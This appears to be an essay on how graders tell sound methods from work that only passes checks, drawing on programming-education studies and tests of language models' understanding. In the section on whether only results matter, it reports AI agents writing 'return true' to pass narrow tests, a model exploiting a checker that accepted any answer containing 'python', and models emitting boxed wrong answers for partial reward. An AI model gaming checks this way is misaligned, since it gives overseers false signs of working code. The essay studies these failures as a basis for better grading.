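# Grading conceptual soundness versus surface correctness in AI-generated work

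## What separates a sound solution from one that only looks right

Developers of artificial intelligence grade the output of AI systems both to measure those systems and to train them. Most of this grading depends on a quick check, such as whether a program passes its tests, a final answer matches the key, or an essay contains the expected phrases. Work that passes such a check has *surface correctness*. Work has *conceptual soundness* when its method is valid for the whole problem and a good reason supports each step that matters.

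Conceptual soundness and surface correctness usually go together. When a solution has only one of them, a grader can reward the wrong work, and programming teachers have long seen this happen. Computing education researchers, who study how people learn to program, have been collecting student programs since the 1980s and examining how students came to write both the ones that work and the ones that don't.

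### The rainfall exercise

One of the field's standard exercises asks for the average of some rainfall readings. Soloway (1986), in *Learning to Program = Learning to Construct Mechanisms and Explanations*, gave a bare version in which the program reads whole numbers until it reaches 99999, which only marks the end of the readings, and then outputs their average. Seppälä, Ihantola and Sorva (2015), in *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is?*, surveyed the many variants and found no standard form, though the best-known one also tells the student to leave negative numbers out of the average.

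Soloway analysed such tasks by listing their goals and matching each goal with a plan, his term for a stock solution that experienced programmers know. Calculating an average requires a total and a count. The program reads each number only once, so the plans for totalling and counting have to share a loop, and the division comes after it.

Program A follows this plan but starts its count at 1 instead of 0, so it always divides by one too many. Program B stores the smallest and largest valid readings and prints the point halfway between them, without keeping a total or a count.

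| Readings before 99999 | Correct average | A prints | B prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 1, −5, 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

If a grader runs only the first three inputs, A fails all of them and B passes all of them. Yet changing one character repairs A, while B needs a rewrite because nothing in it computes an average. B passes because the midpoint equals the average when there are only one or two valid readings or when the readings are evenly spaced, as in all three tests. The midpoint and the average differ on the fourth input.

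B is a *shortcut*, a method that gives the expected result on the cases checked but does not solve the problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned where the shapes were and ignored what they looked like. Testing on more pictures of the original kind could never have revealed this, just as a hundred more evenly spaced inputs would not reveal B. Geirhos and colleagues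 point out that the same thing happens in schools, where a pupil who learns the chapter by rote can beat a classmate who understands it, as long as the exam is multiple choice.

A method can be sound or unsound and its result right or wrong, which gives four cases. A has a sound method, with the wrong result as written and the right one once its counter is fixed. B has an unsound method, with the right result on the first three inputs and the wrong one on the fourth. A check that looks only at results correctly accepts the fixed A and rejects B on the fourth input, but it wrongly rejects A as written and wrongly accepts B on the first three inputs.

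Passing B is a *false positive*, unsound work that a grader accepts. Giving A a zero may be a *false negative*, sound work that a grader rejects, depending on what the grade is for. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automated grading, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define both errors relative to the score that the grader's designer intends. They note that this intention is itself a choice, since someone who wants only a correct final answer has no complaint when a lucky guess passes. A deserves zero if the grade is for output, but most of the marks if it is for method, which a grader can award as *partial credit*, points for the sound parts of work that is not fully correct.

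Teachers draw this line in different places. Seppälä and colleagues quote a 2011 description of common practice with the rainfall exercise, in which teachers deduct nothing for syntax errors but give an automatic zero to a program that adds a negative number or the 99999 to its total. That rule reflects convention as much as any discovery about which mistakes are conceptual.

### Sound work and an author who understands it

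A grader may be asking whether the work is sound or whether its author understands it, and the answers can differ. A student can copy a correct program from a forum without understanding it, and a student who understands averages can still type a 1 instead of a 0. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (Lehtinen, Santos and Sorva, 2021) lists several ways students can produce working code without understanding it, including using a half-understood template, trial and error until the tests pass, and plagiarism. It proposes asking students about the code they have just submitted, such as how many times a particular loop will run. In *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021) found that about a third of the students they questioned had trouble explaining their own programs.

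Teachers usually care more about what the student understands than about the program, which is discarded at the end of term. Partial credit gives them an indirect measure of that understanding. Two lecturers quoted in Georgia Tech's *Research Explores Fair Grading in Large CS Classes* recommend giving points for conceptual understanding because the final output may not reflect what a student has grasped. But a program is also limited evidence of understanding, because different causes can produce identical text. The 1 in program A might be a typing slip, or it might come from a *misconception*, a stable wrong idea about how something works (such as that counters always begin at 1), which will produce the same error again.

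Someone who uses an AI system's output often needs to assess only the work itself. A weather service that wants correct averages can repair A and run it without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. The system matters once the service plans to give it a hundred more tasks without checking each one, because the service is then relying on work that does not exist yet.

### Who grades, and how a grade becomes a reward

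People can read a method and give partial credit for it, but they are slow and disagree with one another. A *test-based grader* is a program that runs submitted code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It is fast and perfectly consistent, but it checks only the results. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores work with or without a *rubric* (a written list of criteria with points or levels). It can consider the method, as a person would, and its speed is closer to a program's, but it also makes mistakes. In the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, tests mostly erred by accepting wrong programs, and LLM judges tended to make the same error, with some exceptions. Simple checkers that compare a final answer with a key mostly erred by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2.

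Developers can also use grades to train the model that produced the work. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One popular procedure, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt the same problem several times. It then calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

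Suppose a model makes four attempts at the rainfall problem: a fully correct program, program B, program A, and one that crashes at once. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, which makes the advantages +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces B exactly as much as the correct program and discourages A exactly as much as the one that crashes.

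A reward like this, which depends only on the end result, is an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* instead scores the intermediate steps, and could in principle give A credit for its loop. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that process rewards are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

### Whether only results matter

Some competent engineers think graders should not consider the method. The software company StrongDM works on that view. Under the rules its co-founder Justin McCarthy set out in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), AI agents write all of the code and no human reviews it. StrongDM's companion page, *Techniques*, compares the code to the internal numbers of a neural network, which nobody tries to read, and says correctness is inferred only from the code's observable behaviour.

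There are good reasons to judge software by its behaviour. Customers never see its internal structure. Reviewers who read code have to predict what it will do, and they make mistakes, whereas running it shows the behaviour directly. StrongDM built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of trial scenarios an hour, more than any reviewer could read through. Requiring a good method also invites graders to mark down whatever they don't recognise.

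Mathematicians could verify the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture without knowing how it was found. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials can be undone in the neighbourhood of every point, it can be undone as a whole. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI system Claude Fable. Terence Tao shows in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the check is short. The map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant (−2), as the conjecture requires, but the map sends three different points to the same point, so it cannot be undone. Tao also writes that the formula looks like "a massive miracle" when presented without explanation, and a geometric explanation came only afterwards. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification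 of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). A grader who demanded a recognisable method first would have failed a correct solution.

Unlike most work, however, the counterexample can be checked completely, because one constant and three points settle the whole claim. A program that averages rainfall has to be right on endlessly many inputs, and any grader tries only a few. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states that failing a test is evidence that a solution is wrong, while passing all the public tests is necessary for correctness but does not establish it. McCarthy concedes this. StrongDM's agents found early on that a program consisting of "return true" will pass a narrowly written test, so the company kept its scenarios outside the codebase, where the agents could not write code to fit them.

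That response is reasonable, and it would catch B, since almost any three readings chosen at random would. It would be less likely to catch a shortcut that fails once a year, on an input nobody thought of. A sound method gives users a reason to expect correct results on inputs no one has checked, which is most of its value to them. So far, the two sides want the same thing but disagree about the evidence for it.

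A second reply is that somebody will have to change the program later. Soloway wrote that a program has two audiences, the computer that runs it and the human reader who needs to know why it solves the problem, and that in software change is the norm. If the weather service asks for total rainfall as well as the average, the mended A already holds the total. B holds nothing of use. I find it hard to say how much weight this still carries

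 when an agent can rewrite B from nothing in minutes. The reply does better on responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects to StrongDM's arrangement that the law assumes someone, somewhere, looked at the work, and here nobody did, so a fault is hard to trace to anyone. People also want explanations for their own sake. When Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a huge computation, the result caused a controversy that William Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, put down to a desire for human understanding, with little real doubt that the theorem was true.

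The third reply applies only where the grade feeds back into training. There, a false positive also makes the model more likely to write similar bad programs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that earns part of its reward for putting its answer in a box. The model can't find the correct answers but can easily produce the box, so it soon gives confident, neatly boxed wrong answers. Rewarding a right answer reached by bad reasoning likewise makes that reasoning more likely. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example of such an answer, in which a model picks the correct option about two pairs of magnets after misreading which poles face each other.

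The evidence on how much damage this does is mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks. One was rewarded for passing each task's original tests (about three), and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests instead. The first version was rewarded for 2,821 programs that would have failed the extra tests. On inspection, about 48% of these programs were wrong; in the rest, the fault was not clearly the program's. Yet the two versions scored only 0.2 percentage points apart on new tasks. The model was already producing the same wrong outputs before training, and training did not make them more common.

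Gupta and Joshi, however, report an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. They attribute such differences to whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Adding "python" works on every problem, so the model learns to do it. B's midpoint trick works on only a few rainfall inputs and doesn't help with the next task. Zhang's result also comes from 400 training steps on models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

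## What studies of student programmers found behind working code

To tell whether the stray 1 in program A is a slip or a misconception, a teacher has to find out what the student thinks the computer does. Researchers have been working out how to ask students about this since the 1980s.

### Notional machines and misconceptions

Programmers usually think about a simplified computer, in which variables hold values and lines run in order, rather than about circuits. In 1986, Benedict du Boulay called this simplified computer the *notional machine*. *Planning on Paper* (2026) distinguishes it from a student's mental model of it, which may be wrong. Students use that mental model to predict what code will print. If counters start at 1 in a student's model, the student will probably repeat program A's mistake in the next exercise.

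In a 2017 review of research on beginners' difficulties, Yizhou Qian and James Lehman suggest defining misconceptions as "errors in conceptual understanding", separate from trouble with syntax and strategy. Chiodini, Moreno Santos and colleagues (2021), in *A Curated Inventory of Programming Language Misconceptions*, wanted a definition that would settle individual cases, so they count a statement as a misconception only if the rules of the language are enough to disprove it. Under this definition, the same belief can be right in one language and wrong in another. In Python, for example, `a == b == c` tests whether all three are equal, whereas Java compares `a` with `b` and then compares the resulting true or false with `c`.

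Chiodini and colleagues' online collection, ProgMiscon, had 198 entries for Java, JavaScript and Python. It drew on 15 years of one university course and on 38 hours of recorded sessions in which student volunteers showed what they had mastered. Each entry gives the wrong statement, the correction, and the symptoms a teacher might notice. Chiodini and colleagues distinguish symptoms from beliefs. They class an off-by-one error as a symptom, which might come from a belief that arrays are numbered from 1 but needs further investigation. Anyone looking at program A would likewise need to investigate further to tell whether a mistaken belief lies behind it.

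Program B falls outside the collection. Its author may have no false belief about Python. The mistake concerns averages, or what the exercise asked for, and the definition excludes strategy by design. So a catalogue like this covers only some of the ways a working program can be unsound.

### Wrong ideas that predict the right output

One documented misconception is that `and` and `or` always evaluate both of their sides. Bauer (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tests for it with a program much like this one:

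```python
readings = []
if len(readings) > 0 and readings[0] == 1:
    print("starts with 1")
else:
    print("safe")
```

Python finds that the list is empty, skips the second condition and prints "safe". A student with the misconception expects a crash, because the list has no first item to look up. Now take a more ordinary condition:

```python
if rain >= 0 and rain < 500:
    print("valid")
```

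Here the same student predicts the right output for every possible number. Evaluating the second condition when the first is already false takes slightly longer but can't change the answer. The belief does no harm until the second condition can raise an error or has a side effect, and a beginner could write many correct programs before that happens.

ProgMiscon's AssignmentCopiesObject is the belief that JavaScript makes a copy when a program assigns an object to a second variable:

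```javascript
let monday = {rain: 2};
let tuesday = monday;
tuesday.rain = 9;
console.log(monday.rain);
```

The program prints 9 because both names refer to one object, but the student expects 2. If the last line printed `tuesday.rain` instead, the student would correctly predict 9.

Some misconceptions may show up in code without breaking it. ProgMiscon lists the idea that a Python expression must have more than one piece, and a student who thinks so might write `if raining == True:` where `if raining:` would do. But other people write that out of habit. *McMining* (2025), which used language models to look for misconceptions in student code, found that the models sometimes reported one when the code was correct but inefficient, such as when a student had written a loop instead of using a built-in function.

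Students can also learn the wrong idea from working output. According to a teaching tip that Chiodini and colleagues cite, browsers often display web pages correctly despite many errors in the code, so students come away with a faulty notion of what acceptable code is.

Researchers disagree about how stable students' misconceptions are. The usual definition, which the previous section followed, treats them as stable. *How Students (Mis)understand Conditionals and Loops* (2026) disputes this for programming, where most beginners have little prior knowledge. A physics student may have believed for years that heavy things fall faster, but a programming student may have made up a theory of loops a minute ago to get through the question. The student may also hold a correct idea alongside the wrong one. If so, one wrong answer is weak evidence about what the same student will do next week.

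### How concept inventories work

A *concept inventory* is a multiple-choice test designed to show which ideas a student holds. Each question has one correct option, and most of the wrong options match common misconceptions. In Bauer's question about the empty list, one wrong option is a crash, which a student with the misconception would expect. A student who picks the crash here and the equivalent option in similar questions probably holds the misconception. A student whose wrong answers follow no pattern is more likely to be guessing.

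The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test on forces and motion whose wrong options are based on what students commonly believe. According to *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015), a low score indicates an Aristotelian view of motion, and a score above roughly 60% indicates a Newtonian one.

Lu and Krishnamurthi (2024) point out in *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions* that experts have blind spots and may not realise how many ways there are to misread a program. They drew their list of misreadings from several years of student work instead of inventing wrong options themselves. *A Validated Concept Inventory for Basic Data Structures* describes questions that were written from learning goals and known difficulties, then revised after interviews with students about how they had understood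 them. The interviews matter because a student can choose a wrong option after misreading the question, or the right one for a reason the question's writer never considered.

*Wrong Answers for Wrong Reasons* (2021) surveyed five years of experiments at the main computing education conferences and found that most used tests written just for that experiment, often multiple choice. In a further experiment, students also had to justify each choice briefly. Analysing the answers alone could lead to the opposite conclusion from analysing them together with the justifications.

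### Right answers for wrong reasons

Even a carefully built inventory gives credit for some bad reasoning. In *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018) added subquestions to four of the inventory's 30 questions to check whether students who chose the right option had reasoned correctly. They gave this version to 1,145 university students in Japan. Earlier research had found students reaching the right answer by clearly wrong reasoning on three of the four questions, and those three produced much more error than the fourth. The group estimated the combined error from all four at about 10% of a mid-level student's score.

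In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, Hull, Yasuda and colleagues used data from 500 students on the fourth question to estimate the error in the 26 questions that had no subquestions. They concluded that a student's true score can be less than half the raw score. That estimate assumes all 26 questions behave like the fourth, so the 10% figure is safer.

*The Justification Effect on Two-Tier Multiple-Choice Exams*, by Frank-Bolton, Lawson and colleagues, reports results from four introductory programming exams. Students saw, for example, three print statements, chose the one that would output "Hello, my name is Rose," and then had to give a reason why each of the other two was wrong. On average, 31% of the correct choices did not earn full marks for justification. The share was between 23% and 26% on three of the exams and 52% on the other, which came when many students knew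 they would pass the course and, the instructors think, had stopped trying.

A quarter is still probably too high an estimate of answers that were right for the wrong reason, because a student could know exactly why the correct statement works and lose marks for misidentifying the fault in one of the others. In Frank-Bolton, Robson and colleagues (2026), *Structured Post-Evaluation Interviews and Remediation (SPEIR)*, one class got 75 of 90 choices right on its first quiz and fully justified 50 answers. On the third quiz, it got 49 choices right and fully justified 10 answers. Wording matters too, and the instructors report that one section of another course scored lower, probably because the listed justifications used different terms from the lectures.

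### Asking students about code

Multiple-choice tests use programs that someone else wrote, but in a study David Perkins and Fay Martin reported in 1986, instructors sat with beginners one at a time as they wrote their own. The instructors asked questions such as what a particular element did. These questions helped students move forward, which showed that they already had some of the knowledge they needed. Perkins and Martin called this *fragile knowledge*, which a student has in part but cannot reliably use.

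Fragile knowledge makes it harder to sort students into those who understand and those who don't. It also means that asking the question can change the result, because a student who couldn't have explained the program a minute earlier may work it out while answering.

Teachers can give a whole class "explain in plain English" questions, which ask students to read a short piece of code and describe what it does. Researchers often score the answers using the SOLO taxonomy, a general scale of answer quality, on which "it finds the largest number in the list" ranks above an accurate account of each line. The line-by-line answer may show that the student can follow the code, but not that the student understands its purpose. In earlier research that Lehtinen and colleagues cite, about a third of introductory students failed such questions. Students who do well on them also tend to be better at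 writing similar code.

Researchers then began asking students about their own programs. Lehtinen and colleagues call these questions *questions about learners' code*. Software analyses the submitted program and fills in a template with the student's variable names and line numbers, so two students who solve the same exercise get different questions. Researchers have since asked language models the same kind of questions, as in *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024).

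The 2021 study in which about a third of students struggled used questions written by hand, with free-text answers. Its participants were working adults in Finland taking an open online JavaScript course, and they answered questions after three exercises. In the first, they wrote a small function. Nearly all of the 82 who answered could name its parameters, but 28% could not say how returning a value differs from printing it. Of the 72 whose function passed every test, 27 got at least one of three questions wrong. In the second exercise, a program had to count down from 5 to 0 for each of three rockets and then print "Lift off!". Several students said that the inner loop printed "Lift off!", though their own code printed it after that loop had finished. Of the 66 whose program passed, 20 got at least one of two questions wrong. The third exercise was on programs that respond to mouse clicks.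 Only 33 students answered questions after it, and about half of them made a mistake.

These results depend on fairly generous marking. When asked what the outer rocket loop did, 53% of the 68 students gave an answer that the researchers considered incomplete but still marked correct, such as saying that it went through the rockets. Only 27% also mentioned that it started each countdown. A stricter marker would have failed most of the class on that question.

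Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, repeated the idea with the rainfall exercise. Their participants were engineering students at Aalto University in Finland who had already passed one programming course. Of the 324 who agreed to take part, 291 (90%) submitted a rainfall program and answered the questions, and 79 of these (27%) got at least one question wrong. Thirteen of the 291 programs still failed a test, but excluding those students hardly changes the 27%.

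The questions were multiple choice and deliberately simple:

| Question about the student's own program | Correct | Median course points, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these are variable names? | 249 of 291 | 5,272 / 5,604 |
| From which line can execution jump to this error handler? | 207 of 243 | 5,366 / 4,228 |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 281 of 291 | 5,348 / 3,941 |

Students who misidentified variable names did no worse in the course than the others. Many had overlooked one of their variables or ticked a built-in function such as `print`, which may reflect vocabulary more than understanding. Students who wrongly answered the questions about execution and purpose did tend to get lower results. At most 46 students, or 16%, got one of those two wrong, which is a better estimate of how many had trouble that mattered.

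Even some of those errors were near misses. The second question concerned code like this:

```python
try:
    value = int(text)
except ValueError:
    print("not a number")
```

When the text isn't a number, execution jumps from the line that calls `int` to the `except` line. Of the 36 students who answered wrongly, 33 chose the `try` line, and for 24 of them the right answer was the next line. They seem to have known roughly what the block was for, but not where the error arises.

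In the 2021 study, the link between correct answers and later results also varied by exercise. Among students whose function passed its tests, those who answered all the questions correctly earned a median of 98% of the exercise points in the next four chapters, against 50% for the rest. After the rocket exercise, the figures were 86% and 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students with more programming experience also tended to answer better, so the link may exist partly because those students would have done well anyway.

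### Poor wording and memorised answers

A student can understand a program but explain it badly. In the 2021 study, many students were writing in a second language, and Lehtinen and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a student had misunderstood the program or just worded the answer poorly. One student wrote that event listeners "are activated" when a page opens. This could mean that the browser registers them to run later, which is right, or that it runs them, which is wrong. Students also had little reason to answer carefully, since the course gave the same points for any answer.

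Multiple-choice questions remove the writing problem, but students can guess the answers, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the student wrote the program. Lehtinen and colleagues acknowledge that the rainfall programs were so short that a student who had copied one could still have answered correctly. Written explanations can also be copied. Textbooks often explain what a loop counter does, and a student can repeat the explanation without being able to say what happens if the counter starts at 1. Questions that require students to follow a program's execution are harder to answer from memory because the answer depends on the particular code. Lehtinen and colleagues describe a trial with Java programs in which students got more than 80% right on questions about the text of their programs but less than half right on questions about what happened when the programs ran. The students were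 fairly confident in their answers to both kinds of question.

Another way to test understanding is to give people a task to do with the code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short Java program themselves and produce another with a language model's help. The researchers then planted small errors in both, such as a plus changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. Participants did not have to explain the code and did not know about the test in advance. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Comprehension was significantly lower among those who had relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task.

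Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared 54 computing students who built a small web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets. The agent's users produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code, and across all the students, the accuracy of a game barely predicted how well its author answered. Memory explained some of the gap, since several questions asked students to recognise their own code without looking at it. The agent's users also did worse when asked what a piece of their code was for, but the gap did not persist on questions about how the game would behave if someone changed the code in a given way.

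## Testing whether an AI system grasps the concepts its work relies on

Researchers have also tried these probes on language models. The results are mainly useful for deciding how far to trust a model's unchecked work.

### Questions about generated code

In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas had GPT-3.5 write ten different programs for each of six beginners' exercises, such as averaging the positive numbers in a list. They kept only programs that passed the exercise's tests. Software they had already used with students then generated 399 multiple-choice questions about the 60 programs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each given the exercise, the program and one question at a time, and were asked to answer and explain. An answer counted as correct if it clearly picked the right option and no wrong one.

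GPT-3.5 got 69% right and GPT-4 got 88%, with large differences between types of question:

| Question about the program | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these are parameter names? | 95% | 100% |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 88% | 100% |
| Which is the last line inside this loop? | 40% | 72% |
| How many times does the loop run on this input? | 68% | 86% |
| Which values does this variable take, in order? | 55% | 70% |

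In earlier studies, students correctly answered more than 70% of questions about the text of their programs and 30% to 50% of questions about execution. The comparison is rough because the exercises and programming languages differed, but both models seem to have traced execution better than the average student.

The researchers sorted the wrong answers by the first error in the explanation. GPT-3.5's most frequent errors were misdescribing a step of the execution (31 answers) and miscounting lines (30). Students commonly make the first error too, but the second has little to do with loops or variables, and Lehtinen and colleagues suspect that it comes from having to keep track of line numbers in plain text. GPT-4's most frequent error, with 14 cases, was to give a wrong answer first and then distort a good explanation to fit it. For one averaging program, it answered that the loop ended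 on line 6, explained that lines 6 and 7 were both inside the loop, and still concluded that the loop ended on line 6. An explanation written after the answer may justify that answer without showing how the model reached it.

This probe is also less informative for models than for students. A student should remember writing the program, but the models received it as text in the prompt, as they would anyone's code. GPT-4 was also answering questions about programs that GPT-3.5 had written. So the scores measure how well the models read code. They don't show whether GPT-3.5 relied on the same grasp of loops when it wrote the programs.

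### Misconception items

The 2026 study by Yeltekin and Bauer, the source of the earlier question about an empty list, has more recent evidence on how models trace short programs. For each of the 30 Python misconceptions in the ProgMiscon collection, Claude Fable 5 wrote one four-option question and one true/false question. The researchers checked all 60 questions and revised four of them. Each question includes the wrong answer that a student with the misconception would choose.

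All six of the Anthropic and OpenAI models tested answered all 60 multiple-choice questions correctly. The weakest of the 13 models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, got 50 right, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. Only 27 of the questions made sense without their answer options. When the models had to predict the output for those 27 without options, the six Anthropic and OpenAI models got between 25 and 27 right and Qwen2.5 got 17.

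The models with perfect scores made no errors to compare with students' errors. The smaller models did make errors, but the study reports only how many, not which wrong options they chose. Knowing their choices wouldn't have helped with half of the items, which were true/false questions, because a wrong guess gives the same answer as the misconception.

In another experiment, the models had to answer as if they held the misconception. Claude Opus 5 gave the student's wrong answer on 58 of the 60 items. Qwen3-coder, a model specialised for programming, did so on 27, compared with 52 for the general model of the same size. Qwen3-coder's written reasoning would start from the misconception and then switch to solving the problem. A teacher can usually take a student's wrong answer as sincere, but a strong model will give either the expert's answer or the beginner's as instructed, so the result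 on an item reflects the prompt as well as the model.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probability that models assigned to each wrong option in multiple-choice questions with the share of students who had picked it, and found moderate correlations. Small models made more mistakes than large ones, but their mistakes resembled students' about as closely. Yeltekin and Bauer cite the paper as showing that the errors do not align, but it found partial alignment.

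*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, most of them small, on tasks arranged by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of learning objectives that runs from recalling facts to creating something new. The models answered 266 multiple-choice questions, explained and repaired vulnerable code, assessed 26 web applications and attempted parts of five graduate course projects. They got between 70% and 89% of the multiple-choice questions right on the first attempt. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that performance drops sharply at the higher levels, but their results are more mixed. GPT-5-Mini stayed above the strictest of their three thresholds on all six levels. GPT-4o-Mini met that threshold up to the fifth level at one randomness setting but failed it near the bottom of the scale at another.

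They then grouped the recurring faults in answers that scored 60% or less into 51 misconceptions. Some responses treated MD5, which produces a fingerprint of a file, as a way of encrypting it. Others confused authentication (who a user is) with authorisation (what that user may do), or offered an encrypted connection as a defence against malicious scripts planted in a web page. Studies of security students report much the same confusions, including the belief that encryption solves everything. Siddiq and colleagues think other faults are less human, such as inventing an attack called "Distributed XSS" or confidently contradicting oneself. They also class exaggerated faith in security tools as less human, which is odd because the student studies they cite list it too.

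No students took these questions, so the match is between two lists. A recurring wrong answer is also not enough to show a stable misconception in the sense teachers use. To establish that, someone would have to write more questions for each of the 51 and check whether the same model fails them in the same way. Siddiq and colleagues say they did not aim to design such an assessment.

### Altered programs

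A third kind of probe changes a program in a way that should make no difference to anyone who understands it. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) based theirs on *programming-concept predicates*, statements about how parts of a program behave, such as "renaming a variable does not change what the program does".

They began with a correct solution to a programming problem, altered it without changing its behaviour, and cut both versions off at the same place. A model then had to complete each one, and the problem's own tests decided whether the completed program worked. Suppose a rainfall program totals the valid readings and counts the rejected ones. The original might break off here:

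```python
for r in readings:
    if r >= 0:
```

The altered version reverses the condition:

```python
for r in readings:
    if r < 0:
```

The first program needs the line that adds to the total, and the second needs the line that counts a rejection, with the addition moved under `else`. A model that writes `total += r` in both is reproducing the line that usually comes next in such programs.

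The effect of one alteration is |A(altered) − A(original)|, where A is 1 if the completed program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The model's score for the concept being tested is the average effect over many programs, and lower is better. Hooda and colleagues left out problems where both completions failed because those provide no evidence about the alteration's effect.

Across ten models of the time, reversing a condition changed the outcome for 16% to 33% of programs, while swapping two independent statements did so for 5% to 13%. The largest effect, 34%, came from renaming a variable from its second assignment onwards. Someone who understands comparisons would handle `>` and `<=` equally well, but StarCoder's errors followed its training data, in which `>` was 3.8 times as common as `<=`. Replacing `>` with `<=` lowered the pass rate by 17 percentage points, while the opposite replacement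 lowered it by only 1.5.

*Improving Code Understanding in Large Language Models through Concept-Aware Consistency Learning* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns these alterations into a benchmark called ConceptEval, with up to five altered versions of each problem. Its consistency score is the percentage of problems where a model passes every version, excluding problems where it fails every version. A model that fails every version of 20 problems out of 100 and passes every version of 30 scores 30/80, or 37.5. Four open models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters scored from 24.8 to 38.1.

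Those scores are low partly because the formula is strict. A model with an 80% chance of solving any problem, altered or not, would solve the original and all five variants only 0.8⁶ of the time, for a score of about 26. Real attempts at the same problem are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but some of the failures counted as missing concepts must be ordinary unreliability. Running the unaltered problem six times would show how many.

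Ordinary training on more solutions raised the four models' success on unaltered problems by about 4 percentage points and their consistency by less than 2. Ren and colleagues' method, which trains on altered programs and gives extra weight to the altered parts, raised consistency by 17.9 points on average. But the training programs had the same five kinds of alteration as the test programs. The models may now grasp control flow better, or they may have learned to handle those five kinds of alteration. Testing them on a sixth kind would help to settle which.

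Neither study included a model near today's frontier. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) did, though with only five trials per model. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Claude failed the same check in both of its unsuccessful trials, GPT-5.5 failed a different check in all three of its own, and Gemini failed the first stage four times. This pattern looks more like separate weaknesses than shared misconceptions, though with so few trials the evidence is only suggestive.

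### Defining a concept and misapplying it

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it paired "out" with "soft", and when asked whether those two words rhyme, it answered no. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this pattern after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

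*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, 40% of the productions and 40% of the edits. The paper reports the classification error rate as 0.55 because it doubles error rates on yes-or-no questions, so that 1 means no better than chance. A critical LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three figures to undo the doubling. This appears to be a mistake, since the paper doubles only the classification rate.

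Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it fit the concept. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models hold conflicting versions of a concept. That may be right for GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself less than 5% of the time and still got 41% of the production tasks wrong. The tasks differ, but conflicting versions of a concept alone seem unlikely to explain Gemini's errors.

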